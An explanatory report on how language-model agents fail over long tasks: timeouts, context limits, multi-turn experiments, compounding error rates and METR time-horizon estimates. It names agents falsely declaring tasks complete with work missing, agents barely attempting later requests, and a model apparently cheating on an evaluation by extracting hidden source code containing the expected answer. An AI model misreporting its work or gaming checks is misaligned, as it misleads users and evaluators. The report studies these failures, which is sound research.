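# How language-model agents fail over many turns: timeouts, disengagement and compounding mistakes

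## How an agent's run works and the ways it can end

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that uses tools to act. It runs a command, opens a file or queries a database, sees the result, and decides what to do next. People give agents work that can't be finished in a single reply, such as repairing software or processing refunds. These jobs can be long. On the command-line tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 17 models averaged 88.9 minutes and 9.8 million tokens per run. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

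A model that answers one question is either right or wrong, but an agent can also run out of time, stop with half the work left, or make an early mistake and base later work on it. Many papers since 2025 have described these failures, often using the same word to mean different things.

### The cycle

The model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest: it passes the model tool results, manages its memory and enforces limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, and most other harnesses work similarly. The harness first assembles a text, called the prompt, from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model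 requests an action, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message without requesting an action.

The basic cycle ends the run when the model stops outputting actions, whatever the reason. It does not check whether the work is finished.

A step is one action and the environment's response to it. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to end, and its full record is the trajectory. Papers define a step differently, so their step counts are hard to compare. *Async-RBench* (2026), a test for agents that run several jobs in parallel, counts each model response as one step, however many tool calls it contains. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, counts the user's query, the agent's action and the tool's reply as separate steps.

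An agent can make a mistake at any point in the cycle. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give examples from several kinds of environment in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. In one, a command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent overlooks the error message and issues more commands that depend on the change that never happened. In another, a robot agent told to put a block in the mismatching bowl picks up the block but puts it in the matching bowl.

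The prompt grows with every step, but a model has a context window, which limits how much text it can read and write in total. Bolin notes that an agent could fill this window during a single request by making hundreds of tool calls. Harnesses therefore use compaction, which replaces older text with a summary when the limit is near. The run can then continue, but the agent may lose information it needs. *How the agent loop works*, the AI company Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building toolkit, warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. In one run from *Terminal-World* (2026), the agent hit the context limit at step 21 and again at step 23. The paper's error analysis says that agents in this position lose the detailed memory of what they have already done.

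Most test runs also have a budget that limits time, steps, tokens or cost. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 48 model requests, 64 tool calls and a little over six hours per run, on tasks that its own reference solutions completed in 10 to 18 tool calls. Outside tests, there may be no budget. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on rounds or spending unless the developer adds one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 cases, in 47 of them, where the cycle could repeat with no effective limit.

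A verifier separately tests the final result to decide whether the run succeeded. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a task consists of an instruction, a sealed-off computer environment, some settings and a verifier, and the instruction is the only specification the agent gets. Verifiers usually ignore what the agent claims. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Verifiers can also be wrong. The same article describes a test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it used a loophole in an airline's policy to find a better solution for the customer than the test allowed for.

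### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

A turn, as Bolin uses the word, is one message from the user together with all the agent's work until it hands control back to the user. Anthropic's documentation uses the word for a single round trip between the model and its tools. In its example, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and then reports. That is four turns by Anthropic's count and one by Bolin's. The difference matters when setting a limit, because a maximum of two turns in Anthropic's toolkit would stop that agent before it edited anything.

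Research papers differ in the same way. Zhang and colleagues divide a conversation into turns and each turn into steps. Similarly, a turn in *ToolTurns* (2026) contains a whole series of tool calls and ends when the agent gives a final answer or asks the user a question. But in *TopoCurate* (2026), a turn is a single step, made up of one piece of reasoning, one action and one observation. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) uses both terms in the same experiment, with a turn limit for the planning component and a step limit for actions in the environment.

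"Multi-turn" can mean a long conversation, such as a customer changing a booking three times, or a long job, such as an agent compiling a large program unattended overnight in a single turn. Results about one don't necessarily apply to the other, because agents fail differently when they receive the same work one message at a time.

### How a run can end

There are seven endings worth keeping apart:

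1. The agent hands in a correct result.
2. The agent hands in a complete result that is wrong somewhere.
3. The agent declares the task complete while part of the work is missing. This is a false finish.
4. The agent explicitly gives up.
5. The budget runs out while the agent is still working. This is a timeout, whether the limit was on time, steps, tokens or cost.
6. The context window fills and the harness cannot make room.
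7. The software fails, for example because a server crashes.

Disengagement means that an agent stops working, or sharply cuts its effort, while required work and budget remain. A false finish is one form, and giving up is another. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* distinguishes an agent that calls a "fail" command from one that abstains because it cannot confirm information it needs.

The harness cannot distinguish the first three endings, because in each one the model stops requesting actions and writes a closing message. Anthropic's toolkit labels a normal ending "success", and nothing in the cycle would prevent a false finish from getting that label. Zhu and colleagues call this ending "submitted", which is a better name, and leave the verifier to judge whether the run succeeded. They use a fixed rule to assign each run exactly one terminal reason. A tool call that the server cannot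 parse counts against the model, but if the server itself breaks down, they repeat the run once. A reply that contains text but no tool call ends the run as incomplete, with no reminder, even if the agent has just announced its next action.

Most failed runs can end the same way, by reaching a limit. *Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had five frontier models fill the gaps in partial programs, with at most one hour, $15 and 128 model requests per puzzle. Of 1,500 runs, 624 solved the puzzle, 694 reached the time limit, 56 the request limit and 34 the cost limit. In another 63, the agent stopped without a valid solution. The rest were 17 infrastructure failures, 8 safety refusals and 4 replies that exceeded the output limit. Nearly nine in ten failures therefore came from reaching the time, request or cost limit. Few agents submitted a wrong solution, probably because they had access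 to the program that checks solutions. Without such a checker, agents would likely submit more wrong solutions and more often claim to have finished when they had not.

The harness also affects how often runs end in each way. *Beyond Token Savings (2026)* compared methods of shortening an agent's context on software repairs. The model GLM often reached the time limit with some of these methods, and the model Devstral often reached the step limit with others.

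A test that asks for a single answer can produce only some of these outcomes. The answer can be right, wrong or incomplete, the model can refuse, the output limit can cut the answer short, and a server can crash. But the model cannot use up a budget of steps on repeated actions or fill its context with the results of its own earlier work. It also cannot misreport the state of files or a database, because the grader can see the whole result in the answer.

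### Ending, first cause and final defect

Reports on failed runs often mix up how the run ended, what went wrong first, and what the final result lacked. A timeout is only a way for a run to end. The failure reasons in *UniACE (2026)*, a framework for evaluating agents, include both endings ("timeout" and "iteration limit exceeded") and a cause ("reasoning deficit", which explicitly covers getting stuck in a loop). An agent that loops until it reaches the step limit fits both "iteration limit exceeded" and "reasoning deficit". The framework allows more than one label per run, so a count of runs that hit a limit can overlap with a count of reasoning errors.

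The *Codoku* results show that how a run ends is a poor guide to what was wrong with its final output. On large puzzles, Kimi K3 failed 89 times, always by reaching the time limit. Li and colleagues found that 84 of those runs left no solution to check, while 5 left a filled-in program that broke one of the rules. A run that times out can still count as a success. *Beyond Token Savings* first checks whether the verifier approved a run, and sorts only the remaining runs by the limit they reached.

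The first cause is harder to find, because it can occur long before the end of the run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. Nothing visibly went wrong until step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. Across 1,184 failed runs, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, while the median run lasted 27 steps, so the last lines of a log are a poor place to look for the cause. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed.

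The first mistake in a failed run is not always the cause of the failure, either. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. *AgentRx (2026)* discusses a failed run in which an earlier dataset listed step 3 as the cause because the agent could not open some documents. The agent got past that problem, and something later caused the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* therefore looks for the origin of a failure, which is the earliest departure that led to it, and distinguishes it from the decisive step, whose correction would have saved the run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable (2026)* sets aside a group of diffuse failures in which no single mistake was decisive.

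### Ten files, four failures

In an invented example, an agent has to repair a project after a software library changes its connection command to take the waiting time in milliseconds instead of seconds. Ten files use the command with a wait of 30 seconds, so the agent must change 30 to 30,000 in each. It has 100 steps. The project's own tests check only that a connection opens. The verifier, which the agent cannot see, checks the waiting time in every file and passes the run only if all ten are right.

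In one run the agent updates all ten files but types 3,000 in file seven. The connection still opens, the project's tests pass, and the agent submits its work.

In another run, the agent repairs the first six files without trouble. The test for file seven then fails because a settings file is missing, which has nothing to do with the repair. The agent treats its own edit as the cause and keeps undoing and redoing it, running the test each time, until it reaches the limit at step 100. The edit happens to be undone at that point.

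A third agent finds all ten files, corrects three, and reports at step 12, with 88 steps left, that it has updated the whole project.

The last agent misreads the library's release notes and assumes the new unit is microseconds. It writes 30,000,000 in all ten files, so the program waits more than eight hours before giving up on a dead connection. The project's tests also pass.

| Run | How it ended | What went wrong first | What the result lacked | Pass/fail score |
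|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong value | Wrong hand-in | A slip in file seven | The right value in one file | 0 |
| Loop | Timeout | A wrong diagnosis of a failing test | Edits to files seven to ten | 0 |
| Early stop | False finish | The decision to stop | Edits to files four to ten | 0 |
| Misread requirement | Wrong hand-in | A misreading before the first edit | The right value in all ten files | 0 |

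All four runs get a pass/fail score of zero, as would an agent that did nothing. Sorting the runs by how they ended helps only in part, because the slip and the misreading both led to wrong submissions, although the slip spoiled one file and the misreading spoiled everything.

Partial credit, which *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* gives for completed subtasks, provides more information. With one point per correct file, the runs would score nine, six, three and zero. These scores measure how much of the result is correct, but not how hard the rest is to fix. The agent that misread the unit scores zero, even though a developer who spotted the error could fix all ten files with one search-and-replace.

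## What changes when the same work is spread over several turns

Jobs that take many turns tend to be bigger, so models may score low on them only because the work is hard. A few experiments avoid this problem by giving models the same work once in a single message and once spread over several. In most of them, models did worse when the work was spread out. In one test, which used tasks on a desktop computer, three of four models did better when it was spread out.

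### One instruction in several pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of work, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message is only a question about how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. His speed, his target and the melting rate follow in separate messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and picks the piece that best fits the conversation so far. The tested model is not told that more information is coming.

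The researchers gave 15 models the same instructions either in full in one message or in pieces over several turns, with ten runs per instruction in each condition. Every model scored lower when the instructions came in pieces, by 39% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for writing code, for example, fell from 97.4 to 68.1. Splitting the instructions also meant rewording them, so the researchers tested the effect of the rewording by sending all the pieces as a list in one message. Scores then averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions, so most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several turns.

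An average score can fall because a model no longer solves some problems at all, or because it solves them in only some runs. Laban and colleagues separate these causes by comparing the ten runs of each instruction. Aptitude, their measure of best-case ability, is the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Averaged over the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th percentile fell from 83 to 71 when the work was spread over several turns, while its 10th fell from 70 to 20, so its unreliability rose from 13 points to about 50. Across all 15 models, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

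Some of this spread could come from the simulated user, which words the same detail differently each time. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the method to questions that require searching documents, and gives an example of one clue taking 11 different forms in 15 conversations. But Laban and colleagues ran GPT-4o with the randomness setting at zero, and that cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the whole instruction came in one message. In the conversations, unreliability was still about 30 points, even when the simulated user's randomness was also set to zero. Output still varies slightly at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

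The models tended to propose complete solutions too early, filling the gaps with guesses, and then to keep building on those solutions after they turned out to be wrong. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and wrote long replies, which contained more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others.

The best evidence that the earlier conversation itself lowers scores comes from attempts to fix the problem. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces as a list in a single message and 59.1 when they came one at a time. Repeating all the previous pieces at every turn raised the score only to 65.3, while repeating all of them in a final message raised it to 76.6. That final message contained everything in the list, so the remaining gap of 14 points probably comes from having the earlier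 conversation in the context. This fits with self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when it can see its earlier ones.

In the version presented at the ICLR conference, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that warning the model about incomplete instructions improved scores by about 1%. When a conversation has gone wrong, they advise users to gather the requirements into one message and start again.

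Splitting an instruction into just two pieces can make a model perform worse. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell from 81 to 38 with two pieces and to 19 with eight. These instructions were more complex than average, so the drop may be smaller for simpler requests.

The newest models in this work date from 2025, so the evidence on 2026 models comes from other tests. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. The best, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. The test had no single-message version, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from spreading the work over several turns.

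### Merging failed conversations into one message

In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in reverse. They started with conversations in which models had failed and put everything the user had said into one message.

One test has 490 scenarios in which a simulated user adds facts, changes plans and finally asks for something. Only the model's last reply is graded. In one scenario, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees asks about working with a nearby coffee shop. The owner then adds daily deliveries at 6 a.m., a staffed counter, catering, an online store and subscription boxes, and asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the model has to recognise that the bakery can't manage all of this. Nine models each passed between 43% and 60% of the scenarios.

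The merging experiment used four models and an earlier version of the scenarios. Of 320 cases that a model had consistently failed, half became consistent passes after merging. As a control, Chen and colleagues merged 342 cases that a model had consistently passed.

| Type of scenario | Failed cases that passed after merging | Passed cases that still passed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts change during the conversation | 81% | 91% |
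| Constraints conflict | 78% | 92% |
| A firm rule overrides a preference | 55% | 73% |
| The request keeps growing | 34% | 55% |
| The original plan no longer makes sense | 2% | 14% |

In the first two groups, the models could clearly handle the information but failed because of how it arrived. The last two groups are harder to interpret. Merging turned nearly half of the passes on growing requests and 19 of the 22 passes on outdated plans into failures, so it must have removed something useful, perhaps the model's own earlier warnings that the plan was unrealistic.

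Another experiment shows how much a model's final reply depends on the earlier conversation. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, gave the second model the first one's conversation, and asked it only for the final reply. It then passed in 62.5% of cases. When they instead gave the failing model's conversation to the model that had passed, it failed in 60.4% of cases. Reusing a model's own conversation changed none of the results. Ye and colleagues found that models' earlier replies helped them remember minor details, but also led them to keep using old values after the user had changed them.

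Chen and colleagues tested three fixes on 200 scenarios: telling the models to keep track of the user's requirements, having them write running summaries, and having them check the final answer before submitting it. The overall pass rate was 37.2% without the fixes, and none of them raised it by more than 0.6 percentage points.

Each repair helped one model but had little effect on the others or made them worse. Summaries raised the pass rate of the OpenAI model in the test by 7.3 points, while instructions to track requirements lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4.8 points. In one case, tracking led the model to treat a general preference for doing jobs oneself as a strict rule, and it recommended that the user replace an electrical panel without an electrician. Checking the final answer led models to revise 60% of their drafts on growing requests, but it turned no failing answers into passing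 ones. By then the model had accepted the plan, and it edited the details instead of reconsidering the plan itself.

### Coding for a user who reveals requirements gradually

None of these models had to use tools. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with coding agents, using 75 tasks from three existing tests. In one condition, the agent gets the full specification at the start. In the other, a simulated user makes a brief request, inspects the agent's changes and adds requirements over several messages. The same verifier checks the final code in both conditions.

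The strongest agents solved about half as many tasks when the user revealed the specification gradually. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% with the full specification to 24.7%, and Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% to 26.7%. Sonnet 4.6 lost only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with so few tasks. GPT 5.5 took nearly four times as many steps with the user as it did alone, so the agents did not fail for lack of effort.

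Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 label 287 failed runs, with more than one label allowed per run. About a third of the labels were for requirements that the user had stated in an earlier turn and the agent never implemented, and another third were for technical bugs. There are no separate figures for the single-message runs, so it is unclear whether bugs also became more common. About 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned. These omissions are a fault of the test and make the loss look larger than it was.

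The forgotten requirements were usually a small part of the job. By the end, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% of the requirements on average, according to a model that scored their code. But the verifier can reject the result over a single missing function. Kimi K2.6 addressed a much smaller share, partly because in most runs it submitted its work after the user's first correction, before receiving the rest.

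A more forthcoming user helped only slightly. When the user gave the requirements in about four messages instead of seven, the share of tasks solved rose from 25.3% to 29.3% for GPT 5.5 and from 22.7% to 29.3% for Opus 4.8. Most of the loss therefore occurs even in a short conversation, as it did for GPT-4o when the instructions were split in two. Changing the model that played the user mattered about as much. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT 5.5 did.

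### Desktop tasks that arrive one at a time

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joins complete tasks into longer jobs. The tasks come from OSWorld, a test in which agents use ordinary desktop programs by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. ChainWorld has 347 chains of two to four tasks and excludes combinations in which one task would destroy something a later one needs.

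In the single-turn condition, the agent gets all the tasks in one message. In the multi-turn condition, it gets each task only after it has finished with the previous one, and the desktop stays as the agent left it. Both conditions allow the same total number of steps, 75 per task. For a chain of three tasks, the single-turn agent can divide 225 steps among them as it likes, while the multi-turn agent has up to 75 for each.

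A chain counts as complete only if every task in it succeeds. GPT 5.5 completed 15% of the chains in the single-turn condition and 31% in the multi-turn condition. Opus 4.7 rose from 11% to 17% and Kimi 2.5 from 5% to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 3% to 2%. The gains for the first three models are too large to be explained by which chains happened to be in the test.

To find out how the chains failed, Siu and colleagues sampled 40 failed runs for each model in each condition, 320 in total, and had a language model assign one main cause to each failure.

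| Main cause of failure | Single turn | Multiple turns |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss: the right kind of output with a wrong detail | 72% | 47% |
| Fixation: the agent keeps working on the first task and barely starts the others | 8% | 12% |
| Fragmented progress: several tasks started, none finished | 7% | 22% |
| Later-turn disengagement: at most one action on a later task before declaring it done | 1% | 15% |
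| Drift into writing scripts or debugging | 6% | 1% |
| Software or setup fault | 4% | 2% |
| Other | 2% | 0% |

Later-turn disengagement is a kind of false finish in which the agent puts almost no work into a later request. Unlike stopping early on one long task, it happens after the agent has already handed back control at least once.

### From shares of failures to shares of all runs

The table shows each problem's share of failures, which can rise even if the problem becomes no more common. Suppose 80 of 100 runs end in a near miss and 5 in disengagement. If half the near misses become successes, disengagement still occurs in 5 runs, but its share of failures rises from 6% to 11%.

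Each failure type's share of all runs is the failure rate multiplied by that type's share of failures. In the multi-turn condition, for example, Opus 4.7 failed 83% of the chains, and 9 of its 40 labelled failures were disengagement, so disengagement made up about 19% of all its runs (0.83 × 9/40). The next table applies this calculation to both models, using the breakdown by model in the appendix to *ChainWorld*. Some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

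| Share of all runs | GPT 5.5, single turn | GPT 5.5, multiple turns | Opus 4.7, single turn | Opus 4.7, multiple turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15% | 31% | 11% | 17% |
| Near miss | 74% | 50% | 69% | 29% |
| Fixation | 0% | 0% | 9% | 21% |
| Fragmented progress | 0% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Later-turn disengagement | 4% | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| All other causes | 6% | 5% | 11% | 2% |

GPT 5.5 mostly did better in the multi-turn condition. Its near misses fell by 24 points and its completed chains rose by 16. It showed fragmented progress more often but did not disengage more often, although the share of disengagement across the four models rose from 1% to 15%.

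Opus 4.7 shows a very different pattern, with near misses falling by 40 points but completed chains rising by only 6. Fixation, fragmented progress and disengagement made up most of the difference, and these failures leave more of the work undone than a near miss does. Disengagement did become more common for this model. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 21 of the 24 multi-turn failures labelled as disengagement, so the combined figure of 15% doesn't describe GPT 5.5 or Kimi 2.5 well.

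These are rough estimates, because there are only 40 failures per model and condition. GPT 5.5's disengagement fell from two runs to one, which is too small a change to be meaningful. Opus 4.7's rise from zero to nine is much harder to explain by chance. The 95% confidence interval for nine out of 40 is about 12% to 38% of failures, while the interval for zero out of 40 reaches only about 9%. Siu and colleagues also ran each chain only once per model and condition, so the results don't show how much a model varies when it repeats the same chain. This is a serious gap, because Laban and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs.

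The labels are uncertain too. GPT 5.4 mini assigned them from a summary of the results and short extracts from the logs, and the larger GPT 5.4 reconsidered 96 unclear cases. Siu and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. Fixation and disengagement are especially hard to tell apart in the multi-turn condition. An agent that gets stuck on the first task still has the steps reserved for the second, so if it barely starts the second task, it has probably also disengaged.

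### Why the desktop agents did better

Spreading the same work over several turns can still lower the success rate of newer models, but the effect varies. It halved GPT 5.5's success rate in *SWE-INTERACT* and doubled it in *ChainWorld*.

The way the work was divided is a more likely explanation. Laban and colleagues suggest that models suffer most when each new message requires a change to the whole solution. That happens in their own test and in much of *SWE-INTERACT*, where a late requirement can force the agent to rewrite code that already works. In *ChainWorld*, however, each message contains a complete task with its own check, so the agent never has to guess at missing requirements. Once it has corrected a spreadsheet, it usually doesn't have to reopen it for the next task. Getting one task at a time may even help, because the agent has fewer details to keep track of, which would explain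 why near misses became so much rarer.

Separate budgets could also have helped, by preventing an agent from using up its whole budget on the first task. If this were the main reason, many single-turn failures should show fixation. None of GPT 5.5's 40 single-turn failures did, and 35 were near misses, so separate budgets probably explain little of its gain. For Opus 4.7, fixation became more common when each task had its own budget. The exception is Kimi 2.5, where separate budgets could account for the whole gain, because fixation fell from about 17% of all its runs to 9% while completed chains rose by only 5 points.

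The timing of the checks is another possible cause. The verifier checks each task as soon as the agent finishes it in the multi-turn condition, but checks everything at the end in the single-turn condition. If an agent damages its first result while working on the third task, only the single-turn run loses credit, and the damage could look like a near miss. Siu and colleagues could measure this by rechecking all the tasks at the end of the multi-turn runs. Generous scoring doesn't guarantee a gain, though. Laban and colleagues credited models with their best answer at any point in a conversation, and scores still fell.

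How the work is divided between messages is the explanation that best fits the results, but none of these experiments varied it on its own. A direct test would compare two conditions with the same desktop chains and the same budget for each task, checking all the results at the end. Each message would contain a complete task in the first condition, while in the second the details of all the tasks would be mixed together over the same number of messages. If the explanation is right, agents should do clearly worse in the second condition.

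## How small error rates add up over many steps

A longer job gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, however the user divides it between messages. In the simplest model, every step has to succeed, each succeeds with the same probability p, and no step affects another. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step job about 37% of the time.

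Success falls to one half at the length where pⁿ = 0.5, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 6.6 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

For small error rates, the length in the last column is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% prevents only 9 mistakes in 1,000 on a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate on a 200-step job from 13% to 82%.

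Measured success rates often follow this curve. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes against 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length: the exponential decline pⁿ, a straight line and a sudden drop. The exponential fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, which can't happen with a fixed error rate. Task type affected the steepness of the decline almost as much as the choice of model did.

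### A half-life for agents

The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. The pⁿ calculation assumes it is 1 − p at every step. Most real tasks have no agreed number of steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures a task's length by how long people need to do it.

The data came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve relating the success rate to how long the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which this curve crosses 50%. It measures the size of the task, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

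Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If so, its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. That length is the agent's half-life, and it equals its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

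If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The ratio is close to a third because an agent that completes one stretch of work 80% of the time completes three in a row about 51% of the time (0.8³). METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The half-life curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord did not compare the fits formally and called the evidence "merely suggestive".

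Other results suggested that the hazard was not constant. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts a factor of about three. Agents therefore failed on short tasks more often than their half-lives implied. People differed even more from the prediction. They completed about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours and still more than a fifth of those that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate below 1%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.)

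### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026 and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that used the Weibull curve. On this curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if k is higher. The estimates of k were mostly around 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people.

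The choice of curve makes a large difference when a job needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 3 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizon can be 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

The hazard can fall over the course of a run even if agents don't become more reliable as they work, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of steps on half of its tasks and at 10% of steps on the other half. At the start, the average hazard is 5.5%. By step 50, nearly all the runs that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the average hazard is 1.1%, although the failure rate on each task hasn't changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

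Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curve could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard if an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The original paper's ratios were in that range. The hazard could also rise within every task, and neither METR's curve nor a Weibull curve can rule this out.

METR reports that in repeated attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, an agent with a 50% success rate would get the same result six times in a row on only about 3% of them. Much of the failure at a given length therefore comes from tasks the agent can't do, not from random slips.

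Zhao used these repeated attempts to estimate how the hazard changes within a task, and found no evidence that it falls. It appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, it appeared to rise for nine of ten in the main analysis but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

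Zhao tested a version of that assumption with chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at 24 steps and again at 48 steps. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

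If the second half of a long chain were as easy as the first, the success rate on long chains should have been at least 76%, based on the result for short ones. Zhao's figures imply that it was at most about 22%. In a further experiment, most of the drop in performance on the steps that short and long chains share came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. When the model received the second half as a separate task with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short chain. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, had an even larger drop on the shared steps.

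Neither model used tools, so the size of the effect may differ for agents. But the experiment shows that a model's accuracy per step can fall as a job gets longer. Developers who measure accuracy on short jobs and calculate pⁿ for a long one may greatly overestimate the chance of success.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The hazard per human minute can't be constant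 across that whole range.

### METR's current measurements

In a March 2026 note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be nearly four hours. Part of this gap arises because METR's curve-fitting method gives great weight to occasional failures on easy tasks. Counting every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success nearly doubled the 80% horizon. It also lowered the 50% horizon from 12 to 9 hours, even though the altered data made the agent look better, because the fitted curve became steeper.

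Newer agents soon became too capable for the test, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If each agent had a constant hazard (the chance of failing per unit of task length), the hazard for leading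 models would be halving at the same pace.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human completion times were treated, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

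### What changes when agents repair mistakes

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that METR counts a run as successful if the agent makes a mistake and then fixes it. The horizon therefore depends on how often agents make mistakes and how often they fix them, while the pⁿ calculation leaves out the fixes.

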